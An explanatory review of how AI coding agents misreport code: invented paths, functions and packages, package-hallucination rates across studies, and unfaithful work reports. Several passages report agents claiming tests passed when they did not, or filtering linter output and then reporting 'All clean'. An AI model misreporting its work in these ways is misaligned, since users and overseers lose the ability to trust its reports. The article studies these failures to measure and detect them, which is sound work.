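# How AI coding assistants misreport the code they work on

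## What coding assistants report, and what counts as a false report

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to help people write software. Early assistants completed the line or block of code that a programmer was typing. Many newer ones are coding agents, which take on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They read and edit files, run commands and report back with little or no human input between steps. Assistants make many factual claims about the software as they work, including which files and functions exist, what they changed, what they tested and how the system works. Some of these claims are misreports, meaning that they are false or go further than the available evidence. Misreports matter because the person who reads them has often not looked at the code.

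### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them, and each saved change is a commit. Most projects rely on libraries, code that other people wrote for reuse. The API (application programming interface) of a library or online service is the set of functions, parameters and types it offers to other code. Authors distribute libraries as named packages through a package registry, a public collection such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and anyone can install a package by typing its name. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. A programmer who has finished a change usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a written description, and a colleague reviews it before merging it into the project.

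*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task description, then searches the model's answer for tool calls (edit this file, run that command) and for a signal that the task is complete. The harness may ask the user for permission before it runs a sensitive tool. If the task is not complete, the harness adds the answer and the tools' output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which restarts the loop. An agent adding a feature might search the code, edit a file, run the compiler, edit again in response to an error, and continue until the tests pass.

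The log of these messages, commands and outputs is the agent's trajectory. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions in this form for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, with user prompts, agent responses and traces of the tool calls in between. When the loop ends, the agent writes a work report describing what it did and what it established. The basic loop has no step that compares this report with the trajectory. The model generates the report, like all its output, from the text in its context. That text usually includes the relevant tool output, so the report should be decent, though this isn't guaranteed.

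Agents also start each session without any memory of the project, so developers write context files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of every session. A typical one lists the main folders, the commands for building and testing, and rules about how the parts of the system may use each other. A README does a similar job for human readers. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined 3,602 context files and found that, for about a quarter of them, the commit that first added the file had visible traces of an agent. So an agent sometimes relies on a description of the project that an earlier agent helped write.

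### How widely developers use agents

Surveys from 2026 found that most developers use agents, but their figures differ. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, reported the highest figure, with 90% using agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it reweighted its sample to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products. In late April, *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of about 1,100 people by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 59% used agents at any frequency, up from 31% the year before.

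The gap between the two surveys may be partly due to the word "agent". Stack Overflow offered a separate option for non-autonomous AI assistance, and some of the 16% who chose it might have counted themselves as agent users in the JetBrains survey. The few weeks between the surveys can hardly explain a gap of that size. The mix of jobs does not explain it either, since full-stack developers in the Stack Overflow poll also came out at 59%. Whichever figure is more accurate, regular use is common. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which draws on more than 30,000 responses, reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day.

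In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated on average that agents had fully written about 47% of their work code in the previous month. This figure is rough. JetBrains calculated the averages from the midpoints of broad answer bands, so those for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

Agent use can be checked without relying on anyone's memory, because many agents leave marks in repositories, such as a co-author line in a commit. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had such marks. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) that the share was 72% to 76% among projects that began after late August 2025. Many of those newer projects are tools for AI agents, which probably raises the figure,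 but users can switch the marks off, which lowers it.

Few developers trust all this output without checking it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, the most common answer to a question about trust. How easily they can verify a statement depends a lot on its subject.

### What a misreport can be about

In an invented example, the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to replace the customers' password form with a login link sent by email. The agent writes the feature and states in its work report that the code for checking links is in `src/auth/link_check.py` and that all tests pass. The repository has no file of that name; the code is in `src/auth/links.py`. The agent ran 60 of the project's 120 tests. The design document, `docs/login.md`, still describes the password form.

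The missing file is an example of a misreported name. Statements about the names of files, functions and packages are usually the easiest to check, because there is a definite place to look. The owner can check a file name by listing the repository's contents at the commit in question, and a function name by searching the source code of the installed version of the library, since functions are added and removed between versions. Package names are harder to check because registries change. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent (a practice known as slopsquatting), so a package that exists today may not have existed when the model produced its name.

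Even for names, a lookup is not enough, because it can show that a path is missing but not that the writer meant the path to exist. Ghimire and Damian reviewed by hand 180 context-file paths that their program had failed to find, and only 76 were real errors. The others included placeholders, examples and files that appear only when someone builds the software.

"All tests pass" is a claim about a past action and its result, so a list of files can't confirm it. The repository may look the same whether the agent ran 120 tests, 60 or none. The owner needs the trajectory, the record of the agent's actions, to see which command the agent ran, which tests it covered, what the result was, and whether the agent edited the code afterwards. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a false or unsupported claim of this sort unfaithful,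 and they found that 37% of the reports they sampled contained at least one.

They also propose questions for anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work. One that is easy to forget is whether the evidence comes from the version the report describes. In one of their cases, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older commit, and the new version had not started yet.

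The design document is a standing description, as are READMEs, context files and code comments. It differs from the other two misreports because the agent never mentioned it. The agent changed the login but didn't update the document, so the next person or agent to read `docs/login.md` will expect a password form. Whether a standing description is accurate depends on the current code. A program can check simple parts, such as whether a folder exists or whether one part of the system imports another, but someone has to trace or run the code to check a description of how a login proceeds.

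Some sentences in these documents are instructions rather than descriptions. Ghimire and Damian cite a context file that forbids importing a certain interface library and adds that the team is removing it. The project contained 132 such imports on the day the rule was written. The rule makes sense as an instruction for new code, but an agent that takes it as a description of the existing code will be wrong.

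### False, outdated and unsupported statements

Each statement in the web shop has a different problem. The file name was false from the start. The design document was accurate until the commit that replaced the password form made it outdated. "All tests pass" went beyond the evidence, though it may be true.

Neither fault is limited to particular subjects. A correct file path becomes outdated when someone moves the file, and a design document can be wrong from the day it is written. For file paths, a repository's history makes it possible to tell the two faults apart. Ghimire and Damian checked the commits to see whether each path had existed when someone first wrote it down. They estimate that about 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start and 44% became wrong later. The first group includes folders from a planned layout that nobody built and some files that seem to be invented.

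This difference affects when a check can find the error. If the owner of the web shop checks every file name in a new report, they will immediately find that `link_check.py` is missing. The same check on `docs/login.md` would have found nothing wrong on the day its author finished it. To catch a document going out of date, someone has to repeat the check when the code changes.

Unsupported statements are harder to classify because nobody yet knows whether they are false. Suppose the owner runs the remaining 60 tests on the same code. If they all pass, the agent's statement was true, but the owner had no good reason to rely on it beforehand. If three fail, the statement was false when the agent made it. If someone has edited the code in the meantime, the new run gives little evidence either way. Yang and colleagues use a later check only when it concerns the same target, conditions and state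 of the work as the original claim.

They also warn, "A support gap does not by itself establish factual falsity." Their unfaithful claims include both those that the records contradict and those that go beyond the records, so not every claim they count as unfaithful is false. Which group a statement belongs to can depend on its wording. If the agent had written "I ran all 120 tests", the trajectory would contradict it, regardless of whether the 60 tests it didn't run would have passed.

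How much evidence is enough to support a claim is partly a matter of judgment. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that an installation command had generated a file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but the researchers' automated detector flagged it. The researchers left 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected unresolved because the records contained too little evidence for a verdict.

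### Error and deceit

A false statement can be an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead. Deceit, as ordinarily understood, requires the speaker to have information against the statement and make it anyway, so that the listener will believe it. Comparing a statement with the facts can show that it is false, but judging whether it is deceitful requires evidence, beyond the statement itself, of how the speaker came to make it.

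Suppose three of the web shop's tests fail, but the agent reports that all tests pass. The owner could get this same report for different reasons. The test command may have covered only one folder by default, and the agent treated "60 passed" as the result for the whole project. Or the agent may have run all the tests early in a long session and found the three failures, but by the end that output was no longer in the text the model was working from. Or the failures may still have been in that text when the agent narrowed the command to a folder without any and presented the result as complete.

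The trajectory helps show whether a false report was deliberate or a mistake, since it records whether the failures ever appeared and what the agent ran next, but it does not always settle the question. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data ran a tool that checks code for errors and filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error. The agent may have filtered the output to keep it short or to hide bad news, and the trajectory is consistent with both. Another agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. That looks like a mistake, if only because it is hard to see what anyone would gain from it.

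Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who credits a claim of success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce misreporting. A model trained this way might tend to report good news in general, without anything like a plan to mislead a particular user. Neither "error" nor "deceit" is obviously the right word for this.

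Evidence about intent has to come from more than one statement. It would be informative if an agent's mistakes nearly always made its work look better, if they became rarer when the agent had been told to expect a check, or if its written reasoning mentioned a failure that its report left out. An agent's admission is limited evidence about intent. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of unfaithful claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded the point. Those concessions help locate the disputed claim, but any explanation they give for it is more text from the same model and also needs checking.

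## Invented file paths, functions and interfaces

The file path that the web shop's agent invented, `src/auth/link_check.py`, had the right folder and ending, and it described what the code does. Invented names in code are often plausible because models build them from patterns in real names.

### How a model arrives at a name

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. Once the agent's model has written `src/auth/`, it has to continue with a file name. The correct name will be likely if it is already in the context, for instance because the agent listed the folder earlier. A correct name will also be likely if it was common in the training data, as the names of the main functions in popular libraries are.

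If neither is the case, the model still produces a name, because the probabilities add up to one. The most likely names resemble those of similar things elsewhere. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of `np.linear_regression`, a function that the Python library NumPy doesn't have. The name is plausible because NumPy does numerical work and linear regression is a standard numerical method.

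The model then continues from the invented name as it would from any other text. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked models to use a nonexistent compiler option for the programming language Rust. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B wrote that the option was unstable and needed a special version of the compiler, then gave installation commands and a troubleshooting table.

Some facts are much easier to get wrong than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the difference by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model that judges badly must also write falsehoods:

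error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. Both corrections are small when there are many more plausible false statements than valid ones and the model's probabilities match its training data well. If the model does no better than chance at separating valid statements from false ones, it misclassifies about half of them, and the bound approaches 100%.

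Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model that has only been pretrained should state falsehoods at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

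File names in a private project are usually absent from the training data, which is worse than appearing once. But they follow more regular patterns than birthdays do, and a guess such as `README.md` is right most of the time. The theorem therefore explains why such errors occur but doesn't predict how often they occur in code. It also describes a model that has just finished pretraining, whereas an agent has had further training and can look at the folder.

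### Where the wrong pattern comes from

Some invented names follow the conventions of other projects. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) describes an agent that was fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent tried to run the tests in `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`. Django creates a `tests.py` file next to the code when a developer starts an application, so the guess was reasonable. But Django's own tests are in a separate folder and run through their own program, `tests/runtests.py`. In another case, an agent tried to import `DVC` from the package `dvc`. The package exists, and the capitalised name looks like the usual name for its main class, but `dvc` has nothing by that name.

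Guessing a name by analogy almost always fails when names follow no pattern. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a repository's full name includes its owner, who may be an individual whose username has no connection to the project. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models given only the project's name invented the owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. These projects were probably also too new to appear often in the training data.

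Other wrong names were correct in earlier releases of a library. Training data contains years of code written for those releases, so a model may suggest a function that the library's maintainers have since removed, or a deprecated one, which still works but which they intend to remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 25% to 38% of API uses across eight Python libraries were deprecated. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a figure of 37.4% for the older GPT-3.5. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that the main cause is the age of the training data.

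Models often fail even when told which library version to use. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that the best models solved only 48% to 51% of the tasks in GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark of Python tasks that each specify a library version. Access to documentation doesn't guarantee success either. In one task from *GitChameleon 2.0*, the right answer depended on whether the specified version of PyTorch already had a module called `torch.special`, and a coding assistant failed even though it could search the internet. Newer models have more recent training data and should do better on these libraries, but libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, so new releases will cause the same problem.

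A name can also refer to something that someone planned but never made. Ghimire and Damian found context files that named such folders. Agents do the same within a single session. Before looking for the tests, the Django agent ran a script to reproduce the bug, and the script imported `repro_app`, a module the agent had not written. Agents often begin a repair by writing and running such a script. A model that has seen this routine many times can probably write the command to run a file without having written the file.

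### Why models guess

Models guess instead of saying they are unsure partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues compare the guessing model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns no points.

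Their later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), illustrates it with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it would rank below o4-mini on accuracy. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above L/(1 + L). That threshold is zero with no penalty and rises to 75% with a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust.

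Coding benchmarks also usually give a zero both to code that fails its tests and to code the model declined to write. But the harm from a wrong guess varies a lot within an agent's work. An agent that tries to open a nonexistent file gets an error message and loses a step or two, so guessing may be a good way to search, but putting the same guess in its report misleads the owner. A model that has learned one general habit of guessing may not distinguish between these cases.

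Researchers have also looked inside the models for what determines whether they guess. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) breaks the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features, which promotes answers like "I can't answer that", appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names suppress it. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers boosted the familiarity features, it named a sport for Batkin too, sometimes chess.

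This can go wrong without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognised his name without knowing a paper he wrote. A model might invent a NumPy function in the same way, by recognising the library without knowing the function, but this is a guess because the experiments used people, sports and papers rather than code.

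There is some reason to doubt the account even for people and sports. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features well beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and they think they found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined similar features that other researchers had published for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Pushing the "unknown entity" feature very hard raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high but naturally occurring value changed the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. So a feature can control a behaviour when pushed to extreme values but contribute little in normal use. Because this result comes from a different model with different features, it doesn't refute the findings about Claude, but those findings are open to the same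 objection.

Models often seem to have some information about what they don't know, but they don't act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the Bielik models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers, although their internal activity separated known from unknown entities almost perfectly. Similarly, in 19% of the fabricated coding answers that Dasu and colleagues collected, the model warned that the thing requested might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.

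Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, argue that invented package names don't come simply from a lack of knowledge either, because a model can list real and invented packages in the same answer. This is weaker evidence, since a model that knew a few suitable packages and guessed the rest would produce the same list.

### How often agents use names that do not exist

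Counts of inventions in generated code depend on what the researchers include. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors in 3,120 pieces of generated code into 12 types under three headings: conflicts with the user's requirements, with the surrounding code, and with knowledge about the world. Invented functions belong under the last heading, and conflicts with the requirements were the most common. Dasu and colleagues define inventions more narrowly. They count an error as an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing the thing it refers to. A loop that stops one item too early is therefore a bug, while an import of a module that never existed is an invention.

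The best evidence on agents comes from Shan and colleagues. They started with a public collection of 80,036 runs from 2024, in which a program called SWE-agent tried to fix reported problems in Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per problem, used rules to pick out suspicious tool calls, and had two researchers check each of these against the state of the files at the time of the call. Of 120,801 tool calls in 4,398 runs, 9,595 (about 8%) were based on a false assumption. Wrong files, paths or working directories accounted for 43% of these, and missing Python modules, functions or other symbols for 42%.

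At least one such call occurred in 47% of the failed runs and 32% of the successful ones. This gap doesn't show that invented names make runs fail, because the failed runs were also nearly twice as long and had more chances to go wrong. Per tool call, the rates are much closer, at about 8.2% and 6.2%. The total also includes calls that are not inventions in the ordinary sense. Some imported a real package that wasn't installed on the machine, and about 15% of the errors were mistakes in using the agent's own tools, such as passing line numbers to a search command that takes a file name.

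More recent agents seem to do this less. When Shan and colleagues ran SWE-agent live on 385 tasks in 2026, their automatic detector flagged 50 of 3,829 actions (1.3%), and 46 of those 50 failed. The method probably explains some of the drop, since the detector missed about 28% of the errors that human checkers had found in their main benchmark. But correcting for a similar miss rate would still leave the figure well below 8%.

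These figures cover only agents' tool calls. There are few measurements of invented paths in what agents write, such as an answer to "where is the login code?", and the rate for tool calls is a poor substitute. The rate in written answers could be lower, because an agent that has just explored the repository may have the right path in its context, but nothing corrects the answer if it is wrong.

Sometimes the false name comes from the user, who may misremember a function or copy it from an unreliable source. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), without any tools, on 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some requests asked for impossible algorithms, and others for packages, functions or options that don't exist. The models fabricated code in 54% of cases. For impossible algorithms, the rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among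 the largest, but for nonexistent packages, functions and options it fell only from 88% to 61%. This makes sense, because a model can learn why an algorithm is impossible, but it can only know that a function doesn't exist by checking.

The fabrication rate also depended on how the request was worded. It was 64% when the user asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. These are not rates for everyday use, because every request was deliberately written to have no solution. On 91 similar requests that did have a solution, the models fabricated something in only 5% of answers.

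### Which errors come to light

Suppose the web shop's agent tries to open `src/auth/link_check.py` while still working on the task. The tool returns a file-not-found error, so the agent lists the folder, finds `links.py` and opens it. The correct name is now in the context, so the agent is likely to use it from then on. In the runs from 2024, agents that recovered from a wrong name in a command took a median of three steps. In 30% of cases, the agent never retried, carried on for a median of 18 steps and eventually failed the task.

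When an agent uses a wrong name in a tool call, the error message lets it correct the name. If a wrong path first appears in the agent's final report, no tool call follows, so the agent gets no error message to prompt a correction.

A model can also invent a method. In one of the solvable tasks from Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 wrote Java code that called a method named `shutdownNow` on a `BlockingQueue`, a kind of waiting list that several parts of a program can share. Java's `shutdownNow` method belongs to a different component, which manages the program's workers. The compiler, which translates the code before it can run, would have caught the mistake, because Java's compiler works out the type of every object and rejects a call to a method that the type doesn't have. An agent that compiles its code gets this error within seconds and can correct the call. Searching the project's files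 would not have revealed the mistake, because both components are part of Java itself.

Python does not check that packages and methods exist before it runs a program. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) explains that different inventions lead to different Python errors, which appear at different times. A missing package usually stops the program as soon as it loads. A missing method causes an error only when the program reaches the line that calls it. A type checker, an optional tool that examines Python code without running it, can find the call earlier, but only if it can determine the object's type.

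If the web shop's code calls an invented method, `mailer.send_later()`, only when the email server is busy, and none of the 120 tests simulates a busy server, all the tests can pass. A customer who can't log in will then be the first to discover the error. Invented settings in configuration files can be even harder to notice, because many programs ignore settings they don't recognise. If the agent sets `link_expiry` but the program reads `link_lifetime`, the links keep their default lifetime and an error message may never appear.

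Commands can also fail silently. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an agent that tried to move into a project's repository before building a website. The move failed without a message, and the agent wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository, 17 steps after it had settled on the wrong location. In the study's runs, the decisive error typically came at about step 7 and became visible about ten steps later.

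Dasu and colleagues estimated at what stage each fabrication in their data would be detected. Of these, 47% would fail when someone installed, imported or compiled the code. In another 43%, the code would run, and only a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation was false. Most of this second group concerned impossible algorithms, but it also included 18% of the fabrications about nonexistent packages and features. In those cases the model attached the fictional name to ordinary working code, so neither compiling nor testing it would reveal the error. Such text can affect later work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 90% of agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code.

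A wrong name may also happen to exist. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) distinguishes methods that exist nowhere from real methods called on the wrong object. Searching for the name alone would miss the second kind. This also happens with packages. When asked for a way to read oscilloscope files, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing `pywfm`. PyPI has a package of that name, so the installation would succeed, but the package is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

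## How often models name packages that do not exist

Researchers have counted invented package names in several large collections of generated code. They count a name as a package hallucination if it was not in the registry when the model wrote it. Their results depend on how they find package names in an answer, what they check the names against, and which total they divide by.

### Two rates

The two usual measures are:

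mention rate = invented package mentions ÷ all package mentions

response rate = responses with at least one invented package ÷ all responses

Refusals affect the response rate, which is the share of responses that contain an invented package name, but not the mention rate, which is the share of all package names given that are invented. Suppose a model answers 100 requests and names two packages each time, and 10 of the 200 names are invented, each in a different response. Its mention rate is 5% and its response rate is 10%. If the same model refuses 30 of the requests, it names 140 packages and invents about seven. The mention rate is still 5%, but the response rate falls to 7% because refusals count as responses.

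This can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention rate (5.02%) and the lowest response rate (2.15%). The study counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts. Without the refusals, its response rate would be about 3.1%, no longer the lowest but still below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The remaining gap is largely because Gemini named more packages, about 0.9 per answered prompt compared with 0.7 for GPT-5.4-mini.

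The measured rate also depends on how it is averaged. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to recommend Rust packages. Across all prompts combined, 63.1% of the packages it recommended did not exist, but the average of the rates for each prompt was 39.8%. The combined figure is higher because the model invented a larger share of packages when it wrote long lists, and long lists count for more in that figure.

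### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the point of comparison for most later work. The researchers prompted 16 models with questions from Stack Overflow and with tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

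They collected package names from the install commands in the answers, but only 7% of the output contained these commands. So they also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would be useful for the task. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Counting repeated names once, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The commercial group had only three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Spracklen and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, since attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would then count as real.

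They also tested whether the same invented names come back, by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker would be more interested in the first group, because a name that comes back reliably is worth registering. In the main experiment, the models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model choose its most likely words almost every time. If the repeat runs used the same setting, that may explain some of the recurrence.

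Few of the invented Python names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were real packages, but for JavaScript. Only 0.17% were packages that had been removed from PyPI. All 16 models did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, which would be expected if those names were rarer in their training data.

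### Five models in 2026

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The current results come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. For that version, Churilov checked each candidate name against the live registries, using two methods per registry on two consecutive days. A name counts as absent only if both methods failed to find it on both days. If someone created the package after the model had named it, the name still counts as invented.

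| Model | Mention rate | Response rate | Refusals | Mention rate, Python | Mention rate, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

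All five mention rates lie between the best result from 2024 and that year's commercial average. The two studies used the same prompts, but their rates are not directly comparable because they collected package names differently. Churilov took names from import statements and install commands in the generated code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models for lists. A model asked to list useful packages may name some that it would never put in a program. The rates are therefore not enough to conclude that two years of progress made no difference.

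Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. That finding is based on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. Later results show that small open models still often invent packages, so size probably matters more than whether a model is open.

Every model named nonexistent packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript (21.3%, against 15.8% in Python). Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are less regular, so a model has more ways to form a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap could also come from correct Python code that the checks count as wrong, as explained below.

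The mention rate also varied with the kind of prompt. Across the five models, it was 2.28% to 3.10% for Stack Overflow questions and 4.79% to 5.44% for the tasks written by a language model. A single figure such as "4% of packages" therefore depends on the set of prompts as much as on the model.

### Correct code that looks like an invention

In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give the example of the image-processing library OpenCV, which programmers install with `pip install opencv-python` and load with `import cv2`. If a checker treats the `cv2` in the import statement as a package name and does not find it on PyPI, it will report an invented package even though the code is correct. The report would be right if the model had written `pip install cv2`, because pip looks for a package with exactly that name.

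The first three versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake. They reported mention rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and said that all five models had invented the same 127 names. Churilov has withdrawn both the rates and the count of shared names. The fourth version uses a table of about 1,157 common import names to recognise correct imports, but still counts a name as invented if a model used it in an install command.

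Import names were the largest correction for every model. Churilov removed 296 mentions from Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented packages, lowering it from 1,394 to 1,098. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages, and 51 were packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the older lists used in the first versions. Another 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were impossible to settle, and one was a variant spelling of a real package.

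The list of shared names shrank from 127 to 104, but the original figure was wrong. Churilov repeated the old method on the stored data and got 139 names, 26 of which came only from correct import statements.

Some errors of this kind probably remain, since the table covers only common import names, and they would mainly raise the Python rate. Churilov notes that Python's rate was still higher after the correction, so import names probably don't fully explain the difference.

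Modules that come with the language cause a similar problem. Python programs can import `os` or `json` without installing anything, and neither is a package on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting such modules as invented packages raised the average Python rate of eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3%. With one of the defences they tested, the difference reached 9.4 percentage points. Churilov also looked for this error and found no cases in the earlier versions.

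Raj and Sahu define hallucination broadly enough to include some real packages. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinated, but half of these referred to packages that exist on PyPI and had suspicious details, such as no listed maintainer. The most frequent was `pil`, with 36 flags. Python code imports the popular image library Pillow as `PIL`, so at least some of those flags probably concern correct code.

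### Why different models invent the same names

The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in Churilov's data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, about 42%. Each model invents many names that the others don't and rarely repeats them, while a small set of shared names comes up often. This fits the 2024 study, in which 81% of the distinct invented package names were each invented by only one of the 16 models.

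Some pairs of models overlap much more than others in the package names they invent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either of them invented. The two Claude models had one of the lowest overlaps, although they come from the same company.

Churilov offers two explanations. The first is that models learn from much of the same public text. If many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name or by its import name, several models may learn that name and put it in an install command. The second is that models extend a naming convention too far. The JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like npm package names. Ember ships these modules inside its main package, so nobody can install them separately, but all five models named such modules as packages.

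The prompts may be a third cause. About half of them came from descriptions of real packages, and a description can lead several models to reconstruct the same wrong name. Spracklen and colleagues print a prompt that requests a rate limiter for the web framework Flask "using the 'limiter' library", though the usual package is called Flask-Limiter. A model that copies the name from the prompt isn't really inventing it, and five models can easily copy the same name. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character, which is compatible with all three explanations.

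### Rust, Go and small local models

Packages in Rust are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of the 48,494 crate references in the resulting code, 22.23% were not in their list of real crates. The rates ranged from 16.18% for Gemini to 26.90% for Claude. Unlike in the Python studies, neither a model's size nor its temperature made a clear difference. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters had rates of 20.41% and 20.07%.

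This 22% is probably too high. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47% of the invented names were parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate crates, most often `thread`. However, after importing `std::thread`, Rust code can correctly call `thread::spawn`, and one of their search patterns treats whatever comes before the double colon as a crate name. Unless they also checked the imports, they would have counted correct code as an error.

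Other names on their list also suggest an extraction error. `myenum` looks like a type that the generated program defined for itself. `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset` are ordinary Rust types with a "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. Such an error would affect large and small models alike, which could explain why model size seemed not to matter.

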